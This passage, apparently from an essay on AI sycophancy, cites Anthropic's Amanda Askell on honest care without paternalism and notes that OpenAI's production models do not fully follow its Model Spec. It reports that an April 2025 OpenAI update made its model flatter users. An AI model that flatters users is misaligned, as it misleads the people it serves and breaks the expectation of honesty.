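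Anthropic has a similar view of flattery. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character, says that telling people something hard to hear is a way of caring for them, if it isn't harsh. Askell adds that people like others to look out for them "without being paternalistic".

These statements describe how a model should behave, but they do not specify which user signals a developer trains on or how heavily it weights them. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes OpenAI's own statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, when OpenAI released the update that made its model flatter users.
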